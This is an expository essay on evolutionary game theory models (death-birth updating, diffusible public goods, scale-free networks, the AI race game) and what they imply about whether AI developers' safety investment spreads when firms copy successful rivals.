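An industry with six main developers isn't much larger than anyone's number of neighbours. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, give a condition for populations of any size. When every individual has *k* equally strong links, selection under death-birth updating favours cooperation if

(*N*/*k* − 2)*b* > (*N* − 2)*c*

For a large *N* this is close to *b*/*c* > *k*. For a small one it can be far more demanding.

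| Developers (*N*) | Neighbours (*k*) | *b*/*c* required in a large population | *b*/*c* required with *N* developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 4.26 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | never favoured |

Once *k* reaches half of *N*, the term in front of *b* is zero or negative, and no benefit is large enough. With six developers, three neighbours each is too many. With four, even a ring fails, and with three, no network works. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, illustrates an AI race model with a population of 100 development teams, where the small-population correction would hardly matter, but the correction can decide the result for a handful of frontier firms.

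The ring of six shows where the extra cost comes from. Investing starts with one developer and spreads only to its neighbours, so the investors are always adjacent. The next table shows how strongly copying favours gaining an investor over losing one. A negative number means that losing one is more likely. The table omits a factor for the strength of selection, which is the same for every entry.

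| Number of investors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt towards one more | −*c* | *b*/2 − 2*c* | *b* − 2*c* | *b*/2 − 2*c* | −*c* |

A lone investor pays for two neighbours and receives nothing. Two investors each receive something from the other, but neither has investors on both sides. The comparisons at both edges work as they do on a long ring only when there are three investors and three free riders. Selection favours investing if the sum of the five entries, 2*b* − 8*c*, is greater than zero, so *b*/*c* must exceed 4, as the formula requires. A longer ring adds more entries of *b* − 2*c* in the middle, so the poor odds at the beginning and end matter less.

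The local good from the original six-developer example fails this test. On the ring, an investment costs 1 and gives 0.5 to the investor and 0.5 to each neighbour. The investor's net cost is 0.5, or 0.25 per neighbour, so *b*/*c* is 2, half of what the ring of six requires. To pass, each investment would have to give more than two thirds to the investor and to each neighbour. If it gave 1 to each, the investor would recover the full cost, and investing wouldn't depend on copying. So on this ring, clustering matters only for benefits between two thirds and 1.

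Even then, a favoured practice can be unlikely to take over. In a ring of six firms, suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 6, well above the threshold, and the selection strength is 0.01, as in Ohtsuki and colleagues' simulations. A lone investor's practice takes over about 17.0 percent of the time, and a lone free rider's about 16.3 percent. With no selection, each figure would be 16.7 percent. Investing is therefore favoured, but when it starts at one firm it still disappears about five times out of six. It is much more likely to last if all six firms already invest, but that is almost entirely because of the starting point, not network reciprocity.

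Real links differ in strength, and accounting for this could make a small industry look more promising. Allen and colleagues replace *k* with an effective degree that depends on how developers divide their interactions. When every developer divides them in the same way, the effective degree is 1 divided by the chance that two randomly chosen interactions of one developer are with the same neighbour. Suppose all six developers are linked to one another, but each has 45 percent of its interactions with each of two rivals and spreads the remaining 10 percent over the other three. The effective degree is then 2.45, and the required *b*/*c* is 8.9. If the developers instead pair off and each has 90 percent of its interactions with one partner, the effective degree falls to 1.23 and the required ratio to 1.4.

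A close partnership between two firms could support safety investment that a loose network of six could not. But each firm would have to take its practices mostly from the partner that benefits most from its safety work, because the same weights determine both who benefits from whom and who copies whom.

### Competing with the firms one helps

The effect also depends heavily on the update rule. Ohtsuki and colleagues also tested an "imitation" rule, in which a developer may keep its own practice and weighs its own success equally with each neighbour's. In a large population, this raises the requirement to *b*/*c* > *k* + 2. Under birth-death updating, a more successful developer is more likely to be selected, and a random neighbour then adopts its practice. Selection never favours cooperation under this rule, however large the benefit.

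Under another rule, pairwise comparison, a developer compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006), in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs*, show that this rule is equivalent to birth-death updating, so it doesn't help cooperation either. This is awkward because most people probably have this kind of comparison in mind when they think of firms copying one another.

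Allen and colleagues also let success affect who gives up a practice. In their model, the strengths of each developer's links add up to the same total. The table restates the rules in terms of how firms behave.

| How a practice changes hands | Can selection favour investing? |
|---|---|
| A random developer drops its practice and tends to copy a successful neighbour | Yes |
| A random developer passes on its practice, usually to an unsuccessful neighbour | Yes |
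| A successful developer is likelier to pass on its practice, to a random neighbour | No |
| An unsuccessful developer is likelier to drop its practice, and copies a random neighbour | No |
| A random developer compares itself with one random neighbour | No |
| A random developer compares itself with all its neighbours | Yes, but it takes a higher *b*/*c* |

The difference comes from which developers compete with each other. Under the first two rules, competitors are two steps apart on the network. On the ring, for example, C and E compete to be copied by D, and C's investment benefits B and D but not E. Under the next three rules, immediate neighbours compete, so C is up against D, which receives C's benefit and invests nothing. C trails D by 2*c*, and a larger *b* doesn't narrow the gap because both receive it.

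Allen and colleagues conclude that, in general, for investment to spread, its benefits must fall closer to the investor than its competition does. Clustering brings investors together, but if they also compete with the developers they help, the competition cancels the gain. AI developers may well be in this position, because the rivals most likely to learn from a developer's safety work, or to suffer from its accidents, may be the ones competing for the same customers.

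### Firms that trust their own results

Death-birth updating and pairwise comparison differ in how much a developer knows and whose results it trusts. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes both with two parameters, *s* and θ. When a developer reconsiders its strategy, it looks at *s* randomly chosen neighbours and gives its own results a weight θ between 0 and 1. The neighbours share the remaining weight. Death-birth updating corresponds to θ = 0, and pairwise comparison to *s* = 1 and θ = ½.

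If developers ignore their own results and look at two or more neighbours, the threshold is the one Allen and colleagues found, regardless of how many neighbours they look at. If developers also count their own results, the threshold is higher, and it rises further when they see fewer neighbours. An example is a group of 100 developers with four neighbours each, in which each developer gives its own results the same weight as those of each neighbour it sees.

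| Neighbours seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required *b*/*c* | never favoured | 11.5 | 7.7 | 6.6 |

With no weight on its own results, the figure would be 4.26 for two, three or four neighbours.

Small industries are again much more sensitive to the weight θ that developers give their own results. On the ring of six, where a developer sees both neighbours, Wang and colleagues' formula reduces to a required *b*/*c* of (4 + 6θ)/(1 − 3θ). The required ratio rises from 4 when developers ignore their own results to 6.6 at a weight of 10 percent and 13 at 20 percent. At a third, when a developer weights itself and its two neighbours equally, selection never favours investing. A ring of eight needs a ratio of 13 with equal weights, compared with 3 when developers ignore their own results.

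Wang and colleagues compare the influence of one's own results to status quo bias, the tendency to stick with what one is already doing, especially when it's going well. This tendency may protect investment once it has taken hold, but it also protects free riding, because a free rider next to an investor is usually doing well.

They also simulated populations in which some individuals see more neighbours than others. This made no difference when individuals ignored their own results. When individuals considered their own results, unequal information generally made cooperation harder than if everyone had seen the same average number of neighbours. The harm from individuals who saw fewer neighbours outweighed the benefit from those who saw more. An industry in which one or two developers study their rivals closely and the rest barely look might therefore do worse than its average level of observation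 suggests.

### Joint projects

So far each developer has dealt with its neighbours one at a time, but many safety efforts are closer to group projects. Wang and colleagues also consider the case where each developer runs a project with all its neighbours and joins the projects its neighbours run. Each contributor puts money into every project it belongs to. Each project's contributions are multiplied by *r* and shared equally among all its members, including those who did not contribute. On a ring, each project has three members, so a developer gets back *r*/3 for each unit it puts in and gains from contributing only when *r* exceeds 3.

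If developers ignore their own results, the formula gives a required multiplier of 1.8 on a very long ring, a considerable improvement on 3. The required multiplier rises to 2.45 on a ring of eight and to 3 on a ring of six, where the network doesn't help. This is because the benefits of a joint project reach developers two steps away, who make up a large part of the competition on so small a ring.

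The required multiplier is lower here when the network is more clustered, meaning that a developer's neighbours are more often each other's neighbours too. Clustering made no difference when developers dealt with each other in pairs.

Below a certain level of clustering, the earlier finding about information reverses, and cooperation does better when developers trust their own results more and look at fewer neighbours. Wang and colleagues explain that defectors in such networks can easily exploit cooperators through the groups, so cooperators do better to keep cooperating.

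The reversal is less encouraging than it seems. The formulas imply that whenever clustering is below that level, the required multiplier is larger than the number of developers in the group. A contributor's own share of the return would then more than cover its cost, so there would be no dilemma to solve. Even then, copying can work against contributing, because it rewards developers for outperforming their rivals, and a contribution helps the rivals too.

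Group projects look more promising in large populations. Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, estimate that networks promote cooperation in a large class of group games under death-birth updating. Sheng and colleagues calculate how much this depends on whether contributions reinforce each other. Suppose each developer belongs to two groups of three. If every contribution adds the same benefit, the first must produce more than 2 units of benefit per unit contributed, compared with 3 in a well-mixed population. If each further contribution adds half as much as the one before, the threshold is 3.2 on the network and 4.2 in a well-mixed population. If each adds 50% more than the one before, the thresholds are 1.3 and 2.2.

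Diminishing returns are the more natural assumption for testing, because the first few tests are likely to find the worst problems. A multiplier that is enough in the simple case may therefore not be enough for real projects, even in a large industry.

### Copying some rivals and competing with others

Until now, the developers that affect one another have also been the ones that copy one another (apart from the joint projects, which reach further than the copying). Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, let the two networks differ. Each individual has *h* neighbours with whom it plays, *g* neighbours it may copy, and *l* neighbours who are both. Under death-birth updating in a large population, selection favours cooperation if

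*b*/*c* > *hg*/*l*

If the two networks are identical, all three numbers equal *k* and the earlier rule applies. If they differ, the required ratio is the same as for the network with more links alone when one network contains the other, and higher otherwise. For a developer that interacts with three rivals and may copy five, with two rivals in both groups, the ratio must exceed 7.5. If the developer copied only the three rivals it interacts with, the ratio would have to exceed only 3. If no rival is in both groups, cooperation is never favoured.

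Developers come to resemble those they copy, so investors are near other investors only on the imitation network. A benefit to a rival outside that network is as likely to help a free rider as a benefit to a random member of the population. Extra links have the same effect in either network because *h* and *g* enter the formula in the same way.

Simulations with 100 and 500 individuals agreed closely with the formula, apart from a small correction for population size. In more recent simulations, reported in *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex networks through asymmetry between interaction and replacement*, widening the circle that players could copy at first reduced cooperation in public goods games, as expected. As the circle grew further, cooperation sometimes recovered, or at least stopped falling, but only when players interacted with their direct neighbours alone. When they also played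 with others further away, cooperation didn't spread at all.

Given the formula, it is risky to infer much from visible imitation among AI developers. A developer might copy its safety procedures from the most admired laboratory while sharing customers and accident risks mainly with other developers. Such copying can spread a safety practice quickly, but it can spread a decision to cut testing just as easily, and it doesn't direct the benefits of investment towards other developers that invest in safety.

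### When investing alone is worthwhile

All these results assume that a developer never gains on balance from its own investment. Often it does gain from some safety work, as in Bramoullé and Kranton's model, where a developer with no investing neighbour invests itself. The snowdrift game models this situation with two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather shovel alone than stay there, but would prefer that the other did it. Clearing the road is worth *b* to each driver and costs *c*, which they split if both shovel.

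In a well-mixed population, shovellers and free riders coexist. With a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 1, half the drivers shovel, because both practices then have the same payoff. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often lowers this share, although it can raise the share of cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The shapes that cooperators form help to explain this. In simulations pictured in Science News' *Generous Players*, cooperators form compact clusters in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the snowdrift game they form thin tendrils that expose them to defectors. When it's best to do the opposite of one's neighbour, a developer whose neighbour invests in safety has good reason to stop investing, so compact clusters don't hold together.

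Networks can also help in the snowdrift game. Ohtsuki and colleagues showed in 2007 that they do so under death-birth updating with weak selection. In a large well-mixed population, shovelling is favoured over free riding when the benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. When each driver plays with and copies the same four neighbours, 1.1 times is enough. So the effect of a network on safety work that is worth doing alone again depends on how firms copy.

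### How a firm decides what to copy

None of these rules was designed for companies. Nowak and colleagues apply evolutionary game theory to how ideas and behaviour spread among people, as well as to genes, but that doesn't show which rule describes how a firm sets its safety budget.

Death-birth updating assumes that a developer ignores its own record when it copies a neighbour, which is reasonable in some cases. A new developer has no record and may model its safety work on that of a successful established competitor. An existing developer might do the same after a change of leadership, if the new managers have little attachment to what the company did before.

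Usually, though, a firm knows its own costs and results far better than anyone else's. It knows how many weeks a round of testing took and which sales it lost in the meantime. It would be strange for it to give its own experience less than a third of the weight, and on the ring of six a third is enough to rule out any advantage for investing. Commercial failure doesn't help investing spread either, because networks make no difference when unsuccessful firms are the most likely to abandon their practice and then copy a neighbour at random.

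Safe conduct also spreads less easily because firms see only part of one another's success. They can see competitors' sales and release dates fairly well, but not the disasters those competitors avoided. If developers judge success by what they can see, only the visible part of *b* counts in the comparison, while much of the cost shows up as slower releases. If a quarter of the benefit and all of the cost were visible, the true benefit-to-cost ratio on a ring of six would have to exceed 16 for copying to favour safe conduct, even if developers gave no weight to their own results.

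The assumption of weak selection is easier to defend for some safety investments than for others. Running a few extra tests probably makes little difference to a large developer's overall success, but holding back a major system for months could make a great deal of difference, and then the formulas would no longer apply. Allen and colleagues note that without weak selection, there is no known efficient general method for calculating the result on an arbitrary network. With only six developers, a computer could still do it by going through all 64 combinations of investing and not investing. However, the calculation would require information we lack about the payoffs and how the firms actually revise their practices.

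Unlike the developers in these models, firms can also calculate, negotiate, and make their own investment depend on what others have done. Han's race model allows a little of this by including a strategy that stays safe only as long as the other teams have. A developer using that strategy needs to know what its rivals did in the past, which a developer that merely copies success doesn't.

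## When the benefits of safety reach everyone

In the copying models, safety investment could spread because its benefits stayed mostly among neighbours. Precautions against a catastrophe are a global good, so they also protect developers that the investor never deals with or copies. Many other kinds of safety work fall between these two cases, so it matters how quickly the advantage of clustering fades as the benefits reach more distant developers.

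### Sugar that drifts away

In *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, Allen, Gore and Nowak (2013) modelled microbes that produce benefits which spread beyond their immediate neighbours. Budding yeast, for example, makes an enzyme that breaks sucrose into simpler sugars. In a constantly stirred culture, a cell absorbs only about 1 percent of the simple sugar it produces. The rest drifts off and feeds other cells, including those that don't make the enzyme.

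In the model, a producer pays a cost *c* and creates a total benefit *b*, wherever that benefit lands. Each unit of the good wanders at random from cell to neighbouring cell until one of them uses it. The producer ends up using a share φ₀ of its own good, and each immediate neighbour uses a share φ₁ on average. Practices change hands by death-birth updating. In a large population, selection favours producing the good if

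*b*/*c* > 1/(φ₀ + φ₁)

In other words, the benefit to the producer plus the benefit to one average neighbour must exceed the cost. If the producer keeps nothing and its *k* neighbours split the benefit equally, φ₁ is 1/*k* and the condition becomes the earlier rule, *b*/*c* > *k*.

Benefits that reach developers two or more steps away don't count, because they help the investor's competitors as much as they help fellow investors.

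The next table shows the ratios that follow from Allen and colleagues' formulas. They estimate that sugar in a tightly packed yeast colony travels about three steps before a cell absorbs it.

| Average steps before use | 1 | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long ring | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Large square grid, four neighbours each | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.2 |
| Large well-mixed population | 2 | 4 | 13 |

On the long ring, with three steps, the producer keeps 38 percent of the benefit, each neighbour gets 17 percent, and 28 percent goes further away. The required ratio rises with distance in every row, but much more slowly on the ring, where a unit often wanders back to its starting point.

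The condition is more useful for firms than its origin suggests. On a long ring or a complete network, it holds however strongly payoffs affect success, so it doesn't need the weak-selection assumption, which was hard to defend for expensive precautions. It also holds when benefits spread on one network and firms copy each other on another. In that case, φ₁ is the average share of the benefit that reaches the investor's neighbours on the imitation network.

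Some of the good may also disappear before anyone uses it, as when a safety test becomes outdated before rivals adopt it. Allen and colleagues show that this loss always makes cooperation harder: it leaves less to share, even though what remains stays closer to the producer. With three steps on the long ring, losing the good as fast as individuals use it raises the required ratio from 1.8 to 3.

The model offers an explanation for two experiments on bacteria that seemed to conflict. A thicker medium helped bacteria that release iron-scavenging molecules, but made no difference to bacteria that release a toxin against competitors. In both cases the cells moved less and so had fewer neighbours. But the iron-scavenging molecules also spread more slowly, while the toxin still spread quickly. This explanation came after the fact, though it agrees with a review, *Cooperation in Microbial Populations*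 (2019), which concludes that wider sharing of a public good generally reduces cooperation.

The cells in this model stay where they are. In *Pattern Formation in a Spatial Public Goods Dilemma*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let them move and found that cooperation tended to increase when free riders wandered a lot, and to decrease when cooperators moved toward places where the good was plentiful.

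Allen and colleagues also apply their equations to people who imitate one another in social networks. They consider an action that benefits the actor, benefits the actor's neighbours by a fraction *m* of that amount, benefits people two steps away by *m*², and so on. They give education as an example, because one person's education can raise other people's wages. The larger *m* is, the more easily the action spreads, unless the population is well mixed. On a long ring where *m* is 3/4, the action can spread even if the actor gets back only about 70 percent of what they put in.

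A larger *m* adds new benefits, including some for close neighbours. In the table, by contrast, wider sharing spread a fixed total more thinly, so it always made safety investment harder to sustain. The extension is only a new interpretation of the same equations, and Allen and colleagues don't test it on people or firms.

### Why copying can't sustain a global good

When a good is fully global, each of the *N* developers receives *b*/*N* from every investment. Investors and free riders therefore receive the same benefits, but only investors pay *c*, so each investor's payoff is *c* lower than each free rider's, regardless of the size of *b* or the structure of the network.

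The large-population condition is misleading here. With six developers and equal sharing, φ₀ and φ₁ are both one sixth, which would put the required ratio at 3, exactly the ratio in the original example. The 2019 paper by Allen and colleagues gives the version for a population of any size:

*b*[*N*(φ₀ + φ₁) − 2] > *c*(*N* − 2)

When everyone gets an equal share, the term in square brackets is zero, so no benefit is large enough.

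Most real safety work probably has both a local and a global part. Suppose eight developers stand on a ring, a share *r* of each investment's benefit reaches all eight equally, and the rest goes to the investor's two neighbours. Allen and colleagues don't work through this case, but the answer follows from their finite-population condition. The investor keeps φ₀ = *r*/8, and each neighbour gets φ₁ = *r*/8 + (1 − *r*)/2. The term in brackets is then 2(1 − *r*), and the right-hand side is 6*c*, so copying favours investing if

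*b*/*c* > 3/(1 − *r*)

If the benefit is entirely local, the required ratio is 3, as before. If half of it is global, the ratio is 6, and if 90 percent is global, it is 30.

The global part adds the same amount to everyone's payoff, so it drops out of every comparison. The remaining local good is worth (1 − *r*)*b*, which must still be more than 3 times the cost. Copying therefore favours an investment that gives the investor's neighbours a total of 4 for each unit of cost, whether or not it also protects the rest of the industry. It doesn't favour an investment that gives them only 2, even if that investment would also prevent a disaster for all eight developers.

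*Altruism and Local Interaction* (Hedlund, 2012) reaches a compatible result with a different model. In this model, people arranged in a circle copy successful neighbours, and the public good reaches further than the copying does. Altruists can survive alongside egoists as long as the good isn't fully global. If people also experiment occasionally, altruism lasts in the long run only when the population is large relative to the reach of the good. A handful of AI developers whose precautions protect most of the industry would not meet that condition.

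### Calculating firms and copying firms

A firm that works out its own best choice can behave differently from one that copies successful firms. Suppose six firms share every benefit equally, and each investment costs 1 and yields 8 in total. An investor gets back a sixth of the benefit, or 1.33, which is more than it spent.

| Firms investing | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
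| Payoff of an investor | 7 | 5.67 | 4.33 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.33 | – |
| Payoff of a free rider | – | 6.67 | 5.33 | 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 |

If all six firms invest, a firm that calculates its payoff keeps investing, because it gets 7 and would get only 6.67 if it stopped. Investing gives it a higher payoff whatever the other firms do.

Suppose one firm stops investing anyway, perhaps as an experiment. It loses 0.33, but each of its rivals loses 1.33, so it now earns the most in the industry. A rival that copies whoever earns more compares its own 5.67 with that firm's 6.67 and stops too. The gap remains 1 as more firms stop, and if the remaining investors all keep copying, everyone ends with 0.

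In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer shows that when firms have market power, profit-maximising firms aren't always the most likely to survive, because a firm can give up some profit in a way that hurts its competitors even more. He calls this behaviour spiteful. In the six-firm case, free riding is spiteful in this sense, whatever the firm's motive.

The contrast reverses when the benefits go only to others. *Altruists Egoists and Hooligans in a Local Interaction Model*, by Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked, studies people who choose whether to help their neighbours. Those who calculate their best reply never help, because helping always lowers their own payoff. Among people who imitate those with high payoffs, altruists can survive if they are grouped together.

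In the ring of eight, a calculating firm gets back an eighth of the global part of its investment and none of the local part. It therefore invests once *b*/*c* exceeds 8/*r*, and the advantage reverses at that point.

| Share of the benefit that is global | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *b*/*c* required if firms copy | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 30 | never enough |
| *b*/*c* required if firms calculate | never enough | 32 | 16 | 10.7 | 8.9 | 8 |

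Copying has the lower threshold until about 73 percent of the benefit is global, and calculation has the lower one after that. But a calculating firm is certain to invest above its threshold, while when firms copy, exceeding the threshold only makes investing somewhat more likely than free riding to take over.

The result in the copying row also depends on death-birth updating. Under the rules that make immediate neighbours compete, only the investor's own benefit can help, and in this example no ratio is high enough, whatever the value of *r*.

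Real firms probably use both imitation and best replies. *Altruistic Versus Egoistic Behavior in a Public Good Game* (Matros, 2012) lets people use either. Altruism may survive if people switch between the two less often than they make mistakes in choosing actions, and if neighbourhoods are neither too small nor too large.

A firm that calculates its choices can still care about its rank. *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* (2025) distinguishes between maximising one's own payoff and doing better than one's opponents, and notes that evolution in a small population needn't lead to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. It also cites evidence, which it calls weak, that older children are better than younger ones at telling which of the two aims a game rewards.

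An AI developer with secure revenue can focus on its own payoff rather than its position against competitors. But if investors and customers mostly go to whoever is ahead, falling behind is itself a loss, and the developer may cut precautions that would otherwise have been worth their cost.

### Which safety work reaches whom

Blomquist and colleagues give some help with sorting safety work by its reach, but part of the sorting has to rest on judgement.

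| Safety work | Who mainly benefits | Basis for this placement |
|---|---|---|
| Product reliability | The developer and its customers | Judgement |
| Security of model weights | The developer, and anyone a thief could harm | Judgement |
| Published methods | Any developer able to apply them | Blomquist and colleagues |
| Prevention of catastrophe | Everyone | Blomquist and colleagues; equal benefit is a judgement |

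Reliability belongs near the private end because a system that makes fewer mistakes is easier to sell. Blomquist and colleagues list reliability among the kinds of safety work that also improve performance. Such work should spread fairly easily through copying, since a developer that does it gains an advantage over those that don't.

Model weights are the numbers that a system learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the system. Protecting them keeps a very expensive asset out of competitors' hands, which is a private benefit. It also makes it harder for criminals or hostile states to misuse the system, which benefits everyone. No one knows how the total benefit divides between the two, but the division affects whether investors earn more than free riders. In the six-firm case with a total benefit of 8, they do once each investor keeps over 27 percent of the benefit from its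 own investment, if its five rivals split the rest equally.

Published methods spread widely but unevenly. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the expertise needed to develop and apply safety knowledge is concentrated in a few institutions and regions. They also expect that methods a developer initially withholds will eventually influence the whole field.

A developer that cares about its rank has a reason to delay publication. Suppose a method costs 1 to develop and is worth 3 to its inventor and 1 to each rival that learns of it. The inventor nets 2 whether or not it publishes, but it leads each rival by 2 if it keeps the method secret and by only 1 if it publishes. Blomquist and colleagues raise a related worry that describing safety as a global public good might discourage private research, because companies would expect to pay for advances and then have to share them.

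Preventing a catastrophe is the clearest global good of the four, but developers might still not benefit from it equally. A developer with more revenue and a longer future has more to lose, so it might find precautions worthwhile that a struggling competitor would not.

The four kinds also overlap in practice. Blomquist and colleagues observe that nuclear, aviation and food safety all began with local or national problems and only later led to international standards, and that measures against local risks often reduce wider ones too. Tests that a developer runs to satisfy its customers may also catch faults that could have harmed the whole industry. Other developers can copy those tests for their local benefits, which spreads the wider protection too. Holding back a finished system for several months benefits customers and neighbours much less, so a developer would have to decide that its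 own share of the global benefit justified bearing the entire loss from the delay.

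## Unequally connected developers and the AI race game

The copying models described so far gave every developer the same number of neighbours. In real industries, some companies compete in many markets and others in only one or two. If developers copy successful neighbours, a company with many links, or hub, could spread its habits, good or bad, faster than others. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested this on simulated AI developers in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, building on earlier research about hubs in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

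### Why a cooperating hub does well

Most of this research uses scale-free networks, in which most actors have few links and a few, called hubs, have very many. Santos and Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperation thrives on such networks. Szabó and Fáth, in their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, explain this with two hubs linked to each other and to many less connected actors.

Suppose hubs X and Y each have ten followers with no other links. An investor pays 1 for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives 3. X invests, Y free rides, and half of each hub's followers invest.

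| Followers who invest | Payoff of X, which invests | Payoff of Y, which free rides |
|---|---|---|
| Half of X's and half of Y's | 4 | 18 |
| All of X's and none of Y's | 19 | 3 |

At first Y earns far more than X. Both hubs earn more than their followers, so each hub's followers copy it. This raises X's earnings and leaves Y with nobody to exploit except X. Y may then compare itself with X and start investing in safety.

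The outcome depends heavily on when Y switches to investing. If at least four of its followers still invest at that point, Y earns more than its free-riding followers and they copy it. If fewer than four do, the free riders earn more than Y, and Y may well switch back. X could also stop investing early, while it is still behind. Without a link between the hubs, Y would never see how well X is doing. Szabó and Fáth report that cooperation disappears when researchers remove the links between hubs.

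Cooperation also depends on how much a hub has to contribute. In the six-developer star, suppose each developer runs a safety project with its neighbours. A, the hub, belongs to all six projects, and each of the others belongs to two. If every project requires a contribution of 1, A pays 6. If A instead spends 1 in total, split equally among its projects, it pays no more than anyone else but still benefits from all six. If contributions are doubled and shared within each project, A loses a net 0.67 on its own investment in the first case and 0.11 in the second. Consistent with this, simulations on scale-free networks find that cooperation does better when everyone contributes the same fixed total. Publishing a safety test also limits A's costs, because A pays for the test once, however many rivals use it.

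Hubs don't always help cooperation. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) finds that results vary with clustering and with whether well-connected actors tend to link to one another. In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts find that when simulated actors have many links on average, an uneven network sustains cooperation only if they can also drop partners and find new ones. An uneven network may therefore not be enough to sustain safety investment in an industry where a few large firms nearly all deal with one another.

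### A race for one large prize

Han, Pereira and colleagues designed the AI race game in *To regulate or not* (2019), and Cimpeanu and colleagues later put it on networks. Two developers race to complete *W* steps. Each round, a safe developer pays a cost *c* and completes one step, while an unsafe developer pays nothing and completes *s* > 1 steps, and the two share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, which they split if they finish together.

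In each round, an unsafe developer has probability *p* of being caught, in which case it earns nothing from that round's market. It may also suffer a disaster that destroys everything it has earned, which has probability *p*ᵣ for a developer that is always unsafe.

The table shows the average payoff per round of the developer in each row, using the example values *s* = 1.5, *W* = 100, *B* = 10,000, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1, with both probabilities set at 0.5.

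| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 51 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe developer | 75.6 | 38.25 |

Two safe developers split the prize after 100 rounds, which works out to 50 a round for each. Each also gets half of the market benefit and pays 1 for safety, for a total of 51 a round.

Against a safe rival, an unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds and takes the whole prize, worth 150 a round. It also earns 2.4 a round from the market, but this averages 1.2 because it gets caught half the time. The chance of disaster halves its expected total from 151.2 to 75.6 a round. The safe rival wins no prize and averages 2.8 a round from the market, or 1.8 after the safety cost of 1.

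Two unsafe developers each get 75 a round from the prize and (1 − *p*²)*b*/2, or 1.5, from the market, before allowing for disaster. The market term includes the extra sales a developer makes when only its rival gets caught. Cimpeanu and colleagues' printed payoff matrix has (1 − *p*)*b*/2 instead, which conflicts with the derivation in their text. Using that term would lower each developer's payoff, after allowing for disaster, from 38.25 to 38.

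These payoffs make the race a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both developers end up with 38.25 instead of 51.

### When the race is a dilemma

When the prize matters much more than the market, Han and colleagues find that the developers do better together by being safe if

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*

In a large well-mixed population, copying favours safe conduct only if

*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The 3 comes from comparing what safe and unsafe developers win in total against one safe rival and one unsafe rival. A safe developer wins half a prize against the safe rival and nothing against the unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins a whole prize against the safe rival and half a prize against the unsafe one, which is three times as much. It also wins *s* times faster.

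| Probability of disaster, for *s* = 1.5 | Better for the developers together | Favoured by copying |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Unsafe conduct | Unsafe conduct |
| 0.33 to 0.78 | Safe conduct | Unsafe conduct |
| Above 0.78 | Safe conduct | Safe conduct |

Han and colleagues call the middle range the dilemma zone, the only range where they see a need to regulate for safety. Within this zone, above a probability of about 0.66, a developer with a safe rival no longer gains by being unsafe, so it does best to match its rival. Developers who are already safe can then stay safe, but copying still tends to spread unsafe conduct because safe developers lose so much when they meet unsafe ones.

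The lower threshold depends on counting payoffs per round, which is debatable. Two unsafe developers share the same prize as two safe ones but get it sooner, so their average per round is higher. Over the whole race, each of two safe developers earns 5,100, while each of two unsafe developers earns that much only if it avoids disaster, so the unsafe developers do worse at any risk above zero. Counting per round makes sense if a developer can start another race as soon as it finishes one. It is hard to justify for a prize that comes only once, and the dilemma zone in this example would then run from a risk of zero to about two thirds.

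More competitors make the problem worse. Han and colleagues also analyse races among several developers, where one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. With *s* = 1.5, the top of the dilemma zone rises from 0.78 for two developers to 0.94 for five, and the same formula gives 0.95 for six.

Staying safe only as long as the rival does makes little difference in a short race, because one slow round at the start is enough to lose the entire prize.

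### When the prize is far away

The incentives change when the prize is so distant that each round's market matters more than the prize. Suppose the race takes a million steps, unsafe developers get caught 60 percent of the time, and their risk of disaster is only 10 percent. The prize adds at most about 0.01 to any payoff. Two safe developers each earn about 1.0 a round. Two unsafe developers each earn 1.16, because they save the cost of safety and, when just one of them gets caught, the other gets its sales.

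Safe conduct nevertheless spreads through copying, because a safe developer competing with an unsafe one earns 2.04 while its rival earns only 0.88. The developers would earn more together if all of them were unsafe. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases.

That conclusion depends on defining social welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out anyone else a disaster might harm. "Useful innovation" in this model means unsafe conduct that benefits the developers as a group, and the public might well not consider it useful.

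### A thousand simulated developers

Cimpeanu and colleagues studied the game on four kinds of network. They allowed only two strategies, always safe and always unsafe, but human players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also responded to what their opponent had done.

| Network | Developers | Links per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 100 | 99 |
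| Square lattice | 1,024 | 4, with a further test at 8 |
| Scale-free, few triangles | 1,000 | 4 on average |
| Scale-free, many triangles | 1,000 | 4 on average |

The scale-free networks grow by one developer at a time. In one kind, newcomers are more likely to link to developers that already have many links. In the other, each newcomer picks an existing link at random and connects to the developers at both ends, which creates many triangles. In both kinds, developers with twice as many links are about eight times as rare.

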